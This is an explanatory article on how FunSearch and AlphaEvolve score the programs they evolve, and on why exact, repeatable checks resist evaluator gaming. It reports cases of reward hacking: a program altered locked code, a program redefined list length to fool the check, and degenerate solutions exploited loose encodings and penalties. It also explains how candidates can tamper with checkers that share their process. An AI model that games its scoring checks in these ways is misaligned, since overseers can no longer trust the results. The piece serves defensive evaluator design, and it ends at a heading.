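# Machine-checkable objectives as a guard against gaming in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

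## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve score the programs they write

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are Google DeepMind systems that search for better computer programs. A large language model writes candidate programs, ordinary software runs each one and gives it a numerical score, and the highest-scoring programs become examples for the next round of writing. Researchers have used both systems on mathematics, where the program outputs an object such as a set of points or a graph, and on practical problems such as assigning jobs to machines in a data centre. *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023) presented the first system in December 2023. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025, and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its release to all Google Cloud customers in July 2026.

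FunSearch and AlphaEvolve score candidate programs automatically, using an evaluator (some researchers call it the verifier), which is code that runs each program and returns its score. The search keeps or drops a program based on that score, so the results are only as good as the evaluator.

### One cycle of the search

A FunSearch run starts from a short Python file. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) shows the file for the cap set problem, on which the system later set a record. The task is to collect as many n-digit strings of 0s, 1s and 2s as possible, such that no three different strings add up to zero in every position (counting modulo 3). The function `evaluate` checks that a collection obeys this rule and returns its size, or returns nothing if the rule is broken. Another function, `solve`, builds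 the collection by going through all the possible strings in order of priority and adding each one that doesn't break the rule. A third function, `priority`, sets the priorities and is the only part that the language model rewrites. At the start, it gives every string a priority of zero.

FunSearch stores programs in separate populations, or "islands". In each cycle, it picks an island at random, draws two programs from it and pastes them into a prompt as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, with the lower scorer first. It then adds the header of an empty `priority_v2` below them for the model to fill in. An evaluator runs the completed program for each value of n the user cares about and combines the results, for instance by averaging them. FunSearch discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or produces an invalid output. It adds the others to the island, and they may appear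 in later prompts.

The draw favours high scores steeply. FunSearch groups an island's programs by their scores and picks group i with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where $s_i$ is the group's score and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls steadily as programs accumulate and then jumps back up. A group that scores 2.3T points more than another is ten times as likely to supply a parent. Every four hours FunSearch also empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

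AlphaEvolve runs the same kind of cycle on a larger scale. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems. FunSearch evolves a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, needs evaluations that finish within 20 minutes on one processor, and takes millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, can spend hours on an evaluation, and needs only thousands of samples because stronger models write them. Its prompts can include background literature and the results of earlier runs. Its evaluator can return several metrics, whereas FunSearch's returned one, and Novikov and colleagues found that using several often helped even when they cared about only one. The model usually replies with a list of edits that each replace one passage with another, though users can ask for complete rewrites.

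The larger scale makes evaluation harder. In the cap set file, `solve` adds a string only if the collection stays legal, so even a bad priority function gives a legal cap set, though a small one. An AlphaEvolve program may build and return the whole object, in which case the evaluator has to check for every possible flaw in it. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which applies this kind of search to computer systems, offers some evidence that freedom to edit matters. It reports that rewrites of whole files led to more frequent and subtler gaming than limited edits did.

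### Search mode and generalizer mode

Calling the language model is slow and expensive, whereas checking a mathematical object often takes almost no time. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, mostly using what they call search mode. In this mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a good construction, meaning an explicit mathematical object whose existence proves a bound. Each program receives the best construction so far and a fixed time budget (100 seconds in their description, 1,000 in Novikov and colleagues'), and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One call to the model can start a search through millions of objects. Early in a run, the successful programs tend to make big improvements on a poor start, and later ones make smaller refinements.

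Search mode creates many more chances to exploit a flaw in the evaluator than the number of model samples suggests, because thousands of programs may each try millions of objects against the same objective. If the objective gives undeserved credit to some unusual objects, ordinary numerical optimisation can find them without the model having written anything that looks like a trick. The next program then starts from that construction and inherits the fault.

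Generalizer mode has a harder goal, which is to find one program that gives good constructions for many problem sizes. Georgiev and colleagues used it on Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite space that contain a line in every direction. Mathematicians want to make these sets as small as possible. Georgiev and colleagues scored each program by running it on many large primes or prime powers and averaging the normalised size of the resulting sets. A program that has memorised one good example therefore gains little. Still, the score covers only the sizes tested, and a pattern that holds for all of those could fail at others.

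### What the user fixes and what the model may change

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* lists three things a user supplies: a problem statement in ordinary language, which goes into the prompt; a starting program, typically a naive one; and an evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify. Two comment lines in the starting program mark where the editable part begins and ends.

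In Google Cloud's beginner tutorial, the task is to place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The model can freely rewrite the packing routine, but the overlap checks and the scoring function stay fixed. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, users of the cloud version host the evaluator themselves, and the service sends them candidate programs and receives scores. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends that the evaluator first check that a candidate is well formed and safe without running its core logic, then test whether it behaves correctly, and only then measure how good it is.

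The comment lines do not prevent edits outside them unless the software rejects such edits, and not every system does. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a run with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, which did not enforce the boundary when it applied the model's edits. The default prompt did not mention the boundary either. At iteration 1,264, the search produced a program that had a better score but also altered "locked" code. The researchers discarded it and reported the program from iteration 1,073 instead.

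A candidate that shares a Python process with the evaluator can try to inspect or replace functions outside the editable part while it runs, even if the text of those functions is unchanged in the file. In addition to a comparison of the text outside the markers, Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* therefore recommends rejecting candidates that call certain system and introspection functions, and keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the model never sees.

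### Why most false ideas die out

Language models often state false things fluently, and in most uses a person has to notice. Here, running the program tests the idea. Suppose the model writes a `priority` function with a comment that wrongly claims strings with many repeated digits make large cap sets. The function runs and produces a small cap set, so the formula above makes the program unlikely to be chosen as a parent. The comment doesn't affect the score, however persuasive it is. A wrong idea uses up one model call and one evaluation, and the search can make a great many of both.

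Breaking a rule can lower a candidate's score even more. In Google Cloud's circle example, a layout with overlapping circles scores minus infinity, and the evaluator returns a short explanation that goes into later prompts. The explanation helps the model fix unintentional mistakes, but it also gives the model some information about what the evaluator checks.

The drawback of such a harsh penalty is that it doesn't separate near misses from poor attempts. One of the mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes as possible, and asked for partial credit so that the score would reflect how close the search was. But the mathematician also worried that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge.

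Google's guidance is divided on whether programs that break hard constraints should get partial credit. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends making correctness a hard gate and calls that the main defence against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, because they give the search a direction. The two are compatible if partial credit only steers the search and a separate strict check decides what counts as a result. Without that check, a program that breaks a rule can still outscore valid programs, despite the penalty.

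Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the evaluator as a guard against the model's confabulations. Novikov and colleagues go further, writing that it lets AlphaEvolve "avoid any incorrect suggestions from the base LLM". "Any" is too strong, because the evaluator removes only mistakes that lower the score, and the search treats a mistake that raises the score the same way as a discovery.

### Evaluator gaming

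Evaluator gaming, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, means getting a high score in a way that does not serve what the score was meant to measure. Suppose someone wants the largest possible set of whole numbers from 1 to 100 in which no two are consecutive. The true maximum is 50, reached by taking the odd numbers. The evaluator checks that every entry in a list lies between 1 and 100 and that no two entries differ by exactly 1, then returns the length of the list. A program that returns a list of a thousand 7s passes both checks and scores 1,000.

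A model could write this program without looking for a loophole, just by forgetting to remove duplicates, and selection would then spread it. At any temperature well below the 950-point difference, nearly every draw from that island picks the gamed program. FunSearch's resets then carry it to other islands. With m islands, each reset empties m/2 of them, and each emptied island copies from the gamed one with probability 2/m, so on average the program reaches one new island. One gamed island becomes two after four hours and about four after eight, even if no other island finds the trick independently. AlphaEvolve's selection rules differ in detail, but *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that in evolutionary search generally, one inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the run meaningless. Its remedy is a second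 AI agent that inspects each candidate's code and bars programs suspected of gaming the score from becoming parents.

Bäuerle and colleagues call gaming a frequent failure pattern in AlphaEvolve experiments. It kept appearing even though an automated critic had already checked each setup for known loopholes. One participant recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." But the study covers many kinds of experiments and doesn't give a rate, so it can't show how often gaming gets past a carefully written exact check.

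### Four links between the goal and the score

People often use "the objective" to mean four different things. The *intended quantity* is what the people who set up the search want to improve. The *encoding* is the formal version of the problem, which specifies the allowed objects, the constraints and the number used as the score. The *evaluator code* is the program meant to implement the encoding. The *number returned on a given run* is what that code outputs for one candidate, on one machine, on one occasion, and it is the only one of the four that selection uses.

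A program can game its score, getting a high number without delivering what people wanted, only if at least one of three conditions fails. The first is that a higher encoded score always means more of the intended quantity. The second is that the code accepts only objects that satisfy the encoding and scores them correctly. The third is that the number returned is the one that the code, as its author understands it, should produce. Google Cloud tells users to answer three questions before they write an evaluator: what the number represents, how the system computes it, and where the computation runs. These questions correspond fairly well to the three conditions.

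In the invented example, the location of the gap depends on what formal problem the user had in mind. If it was "the longest list of numbers from 1 to 100 in which no two entries differ by 1", the code is correct but the encoding is too loose, because it allows duplicates. If it was "the largest set", the code has a bug. One extra line rejecting duplicates fixes either fault, but comparing the code with the encoding can reveal only the bug, not an error in the encoding.

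Real cases have occurred at all three places. *Let the Barbarians In* describes a task of balancing load among a large model's "experts", the subnetworks that share its work. The search achieved excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. The score rewarded balance, and the encoding did not rule out this solution.

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, the programs had to choose which entries to keep in a language model's limited working memory. The problem's encoding set a budget for the number of entries, but the evaluator's code never checked that the selection matched it, and evolution found a program that did no useful selecting.

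An evaluator can give misleading scores even when its code looks correct to anyone who reads it. A mathematician interviewed by Bäuerle and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list and redefined what "length" meant for it. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever value the candidate program returns, even though the evaluator's code hasn't changed. Ordinary noise can also make scores misleading. If the score is a running time, or comes from another language model acting as a grader, the same candidate may score differently on different runs, and a search that keeps the best of thousands will tend to keep those that scored well by luck.

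A gap in the evaluator allows gaming only if the resulting error favours the candidate program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had FunSearch discard programs that ran out of time, some of which might have built a large cap set with more time. Discarding them could lose a discovery but could not produce a false one. Even when nobody knows how to close a gap completely, the person writing the evaluator can often choose whether its errors favour the candidate.

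## Why an exact check resists gaming

The main argument for trusting FunSearch and AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems is that a program can earn a high score only by producing the object people are looking for. This argument is most convincing when the evaluator uses an exact check, a test in integer, rational or symbolic arithmetic that accepts an object only if it satisfies the formal version of the problem. The cap set problem is the clearest example, and its check is short enough to follow by hand.

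### The cap set check

A cap set is a set of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three different strings add up to zero in every position modulo 3. If we treat the strings as points, this means that no three points lie on a line. A line through the point a in direction d consists of a, a + d and a + 2d. These add up to 3a + 3d, which is zero modulo 3.

Any two different points a and b lie on exactly one line, and the third point on that line is

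$$c = -(a+b) \bmod 3.$$

The check therefore takes each pair, computes c and confirms that c is not in the collection, without going through triples. Romera-Paredes (2024) gives a two-dimensional example with four points, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,2), which form six pairs.

| Pair | Third point on the line | In the set? |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (1,0) | (2,0) | no |
| (0,0) and (0,1) | (0,2) | no |
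| (0,0) and (1,2) | (2,1) | no |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | (2,2) | no |
| (1,0) and (1,2) | (1,1) | no |
| (0,1) and (1,2) | (2,0) | no |

The four points form a cap set. The middle column contains all five remaining points in the plane, so adding any of them would complete a line.

Dimension 8 has 3⁸ = 6,561 points and about 7 million lines, according to FunSearch co-author Omar Fawzi's slides *FunSearch: Program Search Using LLMs* (2026). The largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Those 512 points make 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, so the check takes about a million single-digit additions, which is very little work for a laptop. Finding the set is far harder, since Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities in dimension 8 at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, a number with more than 760 digits, and only 4 of their 140 runs reached 512.

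A complete evaluator fits in a few lines of Python:

```python
from itertools import combinations

def cap_set_size(points, n):
    present = set(points)
    for p in points:
        if len(p) != n or any(x not in (0, 1, 2) for x in p):
            return None
    for a, b in combinations(points, 2):
        if tuple((-x - y) % 3 for x, y in zip(a, b)) in present:
            return None
    return len(points)
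```

FunSearch does the same arithmetic while it builds the set. Each time the fixed `solve` function adds a point, it pairs that point with every point already chosen, computes the third point on each line and sets the priority of those third points to minus infinity. Because `solve` then never picks them, the evaluator only has to count the points in the finished set. For a 512-point set, `solve` computes 0 + 1 + … + 511 = 130,816 third points, one for each pair.

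### Four premises

The argument that nobody can game such an evaluator rests on four premises:

1. The check accepts only valid objects.
2. The score is the intended quantity itself.
3. The candidate program can pass only data to the check.
4. Anyone can repeat the check.

Suppose all four hold and a program scores 513 in dimension 8. Then it has output 513 points with no three on a line, and anyone can confirm this. It doesn't matter whether the model understood the problem, copied the answer or was trying to cheat, because the only way to score 513 is to produce such a set, which is the discovery mathematicians want.

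Let V be the set of valid objects and f(x) the intended quantity. The evaluator returns f(x) if x is in V and rejects x otherwise. If the old record is r, any x that scores above r is a valid object with f(x) > r, so it improves the record.

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, use the term "generator-verifier gap" to mean that candidates are hard to produce but easy to check. The gap makes this kind of search practical, but it doesn't prevent gaming, because a check can be easy to run and still be wrong. Preventing gaming depends on the premises, any of which could be false.

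### Where each premise can fail

The short evaluator above must accept only valid objects, and this depends on details that are easy to get wrong, such as how it handles duplicates. If the same point a appears twice, the pair (a, a) gives the third point −2a, which equals a modulo 3. Because a is in the list, the check rejects the list. A programmer who skipped pairs of equal points to tidy the code would let the evaluator accept a list with a thousand copies of one point.

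The line that restricts digits to 0, 1 and 2 matters just as much. Without it, a program could return (3,0,…,0), (6,0,…,0), (9,0,…,0) and so on. Modulo 3 these are all the same point, but Python treats them as different. Every pair gives the third point (0,0,…,0), which isn't literally in the list, so the check would accept a list of any length. FunSearch's `solve` avoids this problem because it picks from a fixed list of the 6,561 legal points.

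Mathematicians have established the exact maximum size of a cap set in dimensions up to 6, so their results can be used to test the evaluator. In dimension 6 the maximum is 112, so a score of 113 would mean that the evaluator was broken or that a program had interfered with it. FunSearch's best scores in dimensions 3 to 6 were 9, 20, 45 and 112, equal to the known maxima. This is decent evidence that the evaluator worked, though it doesn't rule out a fault that the search never triggered.

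A check can also be deterministic without being exact. Wang and colleagues' benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems uses both exact and inexact checks. When the task is to find an object with certain properties, a program confirms every property. When the task is to find a formula for a constant, the program compares the formula's value with a reference value, to 20 decimal places if that many are available. A match is strong evidence, but the formula remains a conjecture until someone proves it. The prompts show at most five significant figures of the constant, to discourage models from fitting a formula to the digits. Nothing about the cap set check has to be hidden, because reading its code would not help a model get a false score of 513.

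Mathematicians who study cap sets in dimension 8 want to know how large one can be, and the score is the size of the cap set, so it directly measures what they want to know. Sometimes a theorem links the score to the quantity of interest. To study how cap sets grow as the dimension increases, Romera-Paredes and colleagues searched for "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. The score was the size of the recipe, but a known theorem converts that size into a bound on cap sets, so a higher score still meant a better result.

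The same researchers once added a second goal, and the way they did it is instructive. They wanted a program that was easier to read, and used a stand-in for readability: how few high-priority points the program proposes that then turn out to be illegal. The score became

$$s(A) = |A| - 10^{-6}\, s_I(A),$$

where |A| is the size of the admissible set and $s_I(A)$ counts the illegal proposals. There are only 3¹² = 531,441 points in the dimension they were working in, so the penalty could never exceed about 0.53. One extra member of the set always outweighed it. A program might have gamed the readability term, but only to break a tie between sets of equal size.

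In other problems, an exact check may not measure what people want. FunSearch also evolved rules for bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. The evaluator counts the bins exactly on a set of sample problems, but people want a rule that will work on future items. Romera-Paredes and colleagues trained on problems with 5,000 items, tested on problems with 10,000, and excluded rules that explicitly used the number of bins, because those might not carry over to other sizes. On the larger problems, the best rule used 0.32% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 3.90% for the standard "best fit" rule. The good evidence that the rule generalises comes from this separate test, not from the exact count. An exact check will also accept a trivial object if it maximises the encoded objective.

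Researchers sometimes replace the exact quantity with another score, because the exact quantity can guide the search poorly. Georgiev and colleagues, for example, tried to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than counting the touching ones, because it showed when the search was getting closer. Romera-Paredes and colleagues likewise say that FunSearch works best with a score that measures degrees of improvement, and that theorem proving was outside its scope because it lacked such a score. As with partial credit, a separate strict check still has to decide whether the cylinders touch.

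FunSearch's published design guards against gaming less well than one might expect, because it runs the `priority`, `solve` and `evaluate` functions together as one program inside a sandbox (an isolated environment) and takes the program's output as the score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say they use the sandbox to stop programs from doing things like connecting to the internet or using too much memory, and to cut off programs that run too long. Neither restriction prevents a `priority` function from replacing another function that `solve` or `evaluate` calls later.

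For an object like a cap set, it is simple to prevent the candidate program from tampering with the check. The candidate writes its points to a file as plain digits and exits. A separate program, which the candidate could never access, then reads the file and checks the points. A 512-point set in dimension 8 is 4,096 digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and such data can't change how the checker measures length.

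Anyone can repeat the check, because FunSearch's public code repository contains the cap sets in numerical form. A sceptic can test the 512-point set with new code, without relying on the language model, the search or Google DeepMind's evaluator. That code could use a different method, such as confirming that none of the 7,173,360 lines has three points in the set. Repeating the check also makes up for any weakness in the sandbox, because if a program had tampered with the score during the run, the published points would fail the new check.

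Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the 512 points fall into four blocks of 128, each with its own rule. The first block, for instance, is a particular half of all the strings that contain no zeros. They also wrote a short function that builds the same set from these rules, without the evolved `priority` function.

A check isn't repeatable if it scores running time, which varies between runs and machines, or if only one organisation can run it. Wang and colleagues published their checking scripts. They contrast this with FrontierMath, another mathematics benchmark, where people have to buy access to the verifier for the open problems.

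### What happens as the search grows

A noisy evaluator becomes less trustworthy the more candidates it scores. Write

$$\text{score} = \text{true value} + \text{error},$$

and suppose that N candidates are all equally good, with independent Gaussian errors that have mean zero and standard deviation σ. The search keeps the highest scorer. Since the candidates are equally good, the winner is simply the one with the luckiest error, and its expected error is at most

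$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}.$$

The proof is short. Call the errors ε₁, …, ε_N and take any t > 0. Then

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t \max_i \varepsilon_i}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\right] = N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of N positive numbers with their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives a bound of (ln N)/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ. (Nothing in this proof uses independence, so the bound also holds for correlated errors.)

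The bound is 3.7σ for a thousand candidates and 5.3σ for a million, which is roughly the number of samples in a FunSearch run. The actual expected errors are slightly lower, about 3.2σ and 4.9σ. The error grows slowly with the number of candidates, but it can easily exceed a real improvement. Suppose that one candidate in a million is truly better than the rest by σ. It will get the highest score less than one time in ten thousand, and otherwise the search will report an ordinary candidate whose score was inflated by chance. With an exact check σ is zero, so the winner's error is zero however many candidates there are, and a longer search adds chances of a discovery without adding error.

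The formula covers only random error, though. A leaky evaluator, one that accepts some invalid objects, makes the same mistake every time. Suppose one in a million of the objects a search tries is invalid but accepted. A search that tries a thousand objects will probably never encounter one. A search that tries a million has a 63% chance of encountering at least one, and AlphaEvolve's search mode, which can try billions, is almost certain to. The requirement that an evaluator accept only valid objects therefore has to hold for every object the search could reach.

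Learned judges, including language models that grade answers, have both kinds of error. For these it is more accurate to write

$$\text{score}(x) = \text{true value}(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where b(x) is a bias that depends on the candidate and ε is random. Grading each candidate k times and taking the average shrinks the spread of ε to σ/√k but leaves b(x) unchanged. If a judge tends to be impressed by confident comments in the code, b(x) is higher for programs with confident comments, and evolution will produce more of them.

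Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited in their experiments. AlphaEvolve lets users add grades from a language model for qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. Novikov and colleagues say these grades can steer the search as an additional score or serve as a filter that discards programs. I expect the filter to be safer when the main score is exact, because a judge that can only discard programs can't raise a score. Wang and colleagues use a language model in roughly this way, to reject formulas that rely on forbidden operations such as numerical integration. If the model misses a forbidden operation, an inadmissible formula gets through, but the formula's value still has to match.

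### A score that contradicted its authors

Georgiev and colleagues describe a case in which AlphaEvolve's score was surprising and the mistake turned out to be their own. The problem comes from the mathematicians de Bruin and Sharma. Take a polynomial of degree n whose roots z₁, …, zₙ add up to zero, and let ξ₁, …, ξₙ₋₁ be its critical points, where its derivative is zero. For which non-negative numbers α and β is it always true that

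$$\sum_k |\xi_k|^4 \le \alpha \sum_j |z_j|^4 + \beta \Big(\sum_j |z_j|^2\Big)^2 \; ?$$

A single polynomial can rule out a pair (α, β), by breaking the inequality. No single polynomial can show that a pair always works.

The researchers already had three pairs that always work, one from an earlier proof and two that follow from it by standard inequalities. They believed these three determined every pair that works. To confirm this, they used AlphaEvolve to search for polynomials that ruled out all the others, and set the score to minus the area of the region that remained. That region stayed larger than they expected.

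In degree 5, for example, the researchers' analysis implied that if β = 0, α has to be at least 3/5. One of the best polynomials of the kind AlphaEvolve found is (z − 2)³(z + 3)². Its roots are 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3, which sum to zero, and its critical points are 2, 2, −1 and −3. The fourth powers of the critical points sum to 114 and those of the roots to 210, so α has to be at least 114/210, or about 0.543. No polynomial ruled out the values between 0.543 and 0.6.

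The 3/5 figure came from an inequality that is tight only when all the roots have the same absolute value. In the case that mattered, the roots were also real, and five real numbers with the same absolute value can't sum to zero unless they are all zero. The researchers had included the sum-to-zero condition in the problem but overlooked it in their analysis. The same oversight led them to expect β to be at least 0.28 at the other end of the region, where α = 0, but the polynomial (z − 1)⁴(z + 4) gives only 84/400 = 0.21.

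Gaming couldn't explain this surprise, because gaming raises scores and this one was lower than expected. The rival explanation was that AlphaEvolve hadn't searched well enough, and no number of failed attempts could rule that out. So the researchers studied the polynomials, worked out why the search had stopped where it did, and conjectured two new inequalities:

$$\sum_k |\xi_k|^4 \le \frac{n^3-2n^2+3n-14}{n(n^2+3)} \sum_j |z_j|^4 \quad \text{for odd } n > 4,$$

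$$\sum_k |\xi_k|^4 \le \frac{(n-2)^4+n-2}{n^2(n-1)^2} \Big(\sum_j |z_j|^2\Big)^2 \quad \text{for } n \ge 4.$$

They report that the mathematician Quanyu Tang later proved both. In *An interpolation approach to Schoenberg type inequalities*, Tang (2025) also proved a more general result that explains why the original analysis had looked plausible. For fourth powers it gives α = (n − 2)/n, which was the researchers' first answer. No smaller value works for even n, because a polynomial with half its roots at 1 and half at −1 attains this one, so the first answer was wrong only for odd n.

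The discovery depended on the search respecting a condition that the researchers had forgotten to use. If the evaluator had also ignored it, AlphaEvolve could have submitted (z − 1)⁵, whose roots and critical points are all 1. That would have appeared to show that α has to be at least 4/5, and the researchers would have been looking for a fault in the evaluator instead of one in their own reasoning.

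### What a construction leaves open

A construction proves a bound in one direction. The 512-point set shows that the maximum in dimension 8 is at least 512, but the maximum could be 513 or much more. Ruling that out would take a proof about every possible collection, which a construction can't provide. The same is true of the growth rate of cap sets, defined as the highest value of (maximum size)^(1/n) over all dimensions n. FunSearch's constructions raised the lower bound to 2.2202, while the upper bound of 2.756 comes from a 2017 proof. Georgiev and colleagues say this is why AlphaEvolve could help with only one of the two bounds for many of their problems.

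A disappointing score is weak evidence that nothing better exists. In FunSearch, 4 of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, someone who did 20 runs would have had about a 56% chance of never seeing it.

The check also doesn't measure importance. The 512-point set beat a record, but on its own it implies a growth rate of only 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, and mathematicians had already reached 2.218 by other means. FunSearch's improvement on that rate came from the separate search for admissible sets, and partly from people who read the programs and spotted a symmetry. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that an expert could have obtained any one of the team's results with a few months' work. With AlphaEvolve, the team got comparable results in a day or two, often in fields where they weren't experts.

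According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on 8. These figures don't measure how often gaming occurred. They count final results, after the researchers had looked at suspicious scores and repaired evaluators, so a problem in any of the three groups could have involved several gamed runs. The problems also differ in how exactly a computer can check them. Some involve finite sets of whole numbers, like cap sets, while others involve continuous functions that the evaluator could only approximate. Georgiev and colleagues say they saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes, including in approximate checks of this kind, but they don't say in how many of the 67 problems this happened.

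## Loose problem encodings

An evaluator can calculate correctly and still score the wrong thing, because someone first had to turn the problem into rules and a score. The rules may allow objects that nobody wanted or cover fewer cases than people cared about, and more precise code can't fix either fault. Penalties are a good first thing to check, since a few lines of algebra often show whether an invalid object can outscore a valid one.

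### Sound and unsound penalties

Paul Erdős asked how large a set A of whole numbers from 1 to N can be if ab + 1 is never squarefree for a and b in A, including when a = b. A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. The best known construction takes every number that leaves remainder 7 when divided by 25. For any two of these, ab + 1 leaves the same remainder as 7 × 7 + 1 = 50, so 25 divides it.

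When Georgiev and colleagues gave this problem to AlphaEvolve, they used the score

$$\text{score}(A) = \frac{|A|}{N} - F(A),$$

where F(A) is the number of forbidden pairs, those for which ab + 1 is squarefree. Since A contains at most N numbers, the first term is never more than 1. A single forbidden pair therefore brings the score down to 0 or below, so any positive score proves that A is valid. The search still gets partial credit, because a set with three forbidden pairs normally outscores one with ten. Most penalties need a separate strict check to decide what counts as a result, but here the sign of the score does that job.

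The proof relies on two details of the code. A has to be a set, because a list of 2N copies of 7 has no forbidden pairs and would score 2. The code also has to check pairs with a = b. Otherwise it would accept the set {1}, even though 1 × 1 + 1 = 2 is squarefree.

The paper appears to state the scoring condition backwards, since it subtracts the number of pairs for which ab + 1 is *not* squarefree. For N = 100, the remainder-7 construction is {7, 32, 57, 82}, which scores 0.04 under the intended rule and −9.96 under the printed one. The set {1, 2, 5}, which breaks the intended rule with every pair, scores −5.97 under the intended rule and 0.03 under the printed one. AlphaEvolve easily found the remainder-7 construction, so the error is almost certainly in the text rather than the code. The same error in the code would have produced an exact check of the opposite problem.

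The same argument works whenever the main term lies between 0 and some maximum M, violations are counted in whole numbers, and each violation carries a penalty of at least M. It fails for violations that can be arbitrarily small, such as overlapping areas.

Georgiev and colleagues met this difficulty in packing problems, where the task is to fit n copies of a shape P, without overlaps, into the smallest possible enlarged copy of P. AlphaEvolve had to minimise

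$$s + \sum_{i<j} \text{Area}(P_i \cap P_j),$$

where s is the scale of the enlarged copy (this version counts each pair once). They say they chose the penalty so that no locally optimal arrangement could contain overlaps. The formula doesn't guarantee this for every shape and number of copies.

Two unit squares, for example, need a containing square of side 2. Suppose a program puts them in opposite corners of a square of side 2 − ε. They overlap in a small square with area ε², so the score is 2 − ε + ε². At ε = 1/2 this is 1.75, which beats every legal arrangement. Multiplying the penalty by a weight w doesn't solve the problem, because the score can still fall to

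$$2 - \frac{1}{4w}, \quad \text{at } \varepsilon = \frac{1}{2w}.$$

Even with a weight of 1,000, an overlapping arrangement wins with a score of 1.99975. The saving is proportional to ε but the overlap area is proportional to ε², so a small enough overlap always improves the score. The penalty works better where flat sides meet. Squeezing a two-by-two block of squares together by ε saves ε but adds slightly more than 4ε of overlap area. A penalty based on the depth of the overlap would fix the two-square example with any weight above 1.

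A low score alone doesn't prove that a packing is legal, so someone has to check for overlaps separately. This doesn't mean the hexagons in the published packings overlap. AlphaEvolve's packings of 11 and 12 hexagons improved on the best known results, and Johann Schellhorn later analysed and refined them.

A related problem is to fit squares into a unit square so that the sum of their side lengths is as large as possible. Georgiev and colleagues gave every invalid arrangement a score of minus infinity, so overlapping squares could not raise the score, but near misses received no partial credit. AlphaEvolve matched the best known constructions for seven different numbers of squares between 10 and 50, but failed to find them for some larger numbers.

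### Trivial solutions

Some objects satisfy every rule of an encoding but are still useless. Georgiev and colleagues had to deal with such objects while searching for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, which concerns how often a small pattern of connections appears in a large network. They represented the network as a graphon, a function W(x, y) that gives the probability of a connection between nodes x and y.

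The conjecture covers bipartite patterns, whose nodes split into two groups with connections only between the groups. Under the conjecture, a pattern with e connections has a density of at least pᵉ in a network whose overall density of connections is p, so a counterexample would need a lower pattern density. A constant graphon, with W(x, y) = p everywhere, gives exactly pᵉ, because each of the e connections is present independently with probability p.

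Georgiev and colleagues used the smallest pattern for which the conjecture was open. It has two groups of five nodes, with every connection between the groups except ten that form a cycle, leaving 15. A natural score for a graphon is p¹⁵ minus the density of the pattern. Every constant graphon scores 0, and if the conjecture is true, no graphon can score higher. A search that maximises this score will therefore tend to settle on constant graphons, which provide no evidence about whether the conjecture is true.

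To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for graphons close to constant. If the penalty is subtracted from the natural score, a positive result still proves the conjecture false, because the penalty can only lower scores. But the search might miss a real counterexample that is nearly constant. AlphaEvolve found no counterexamples. The researchers also used a similar penalty to push the search away from examples they already knew when they tested a conjecture of Borcea's about polynomials, and again found no counterexample.

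Constant graphons technically fit the definition of evaluator gaming, but they are among its milder forms. Nobody would mistake a score of 0 for a counterexample, so these graphons only waste computing time. Trivial solutions do more harm when their scores look like progress. This was a risk in a search for polygons with many equal distances, where the score had to discourage programs from placing corners almost on top of each other.

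### Scoring only perfect squares

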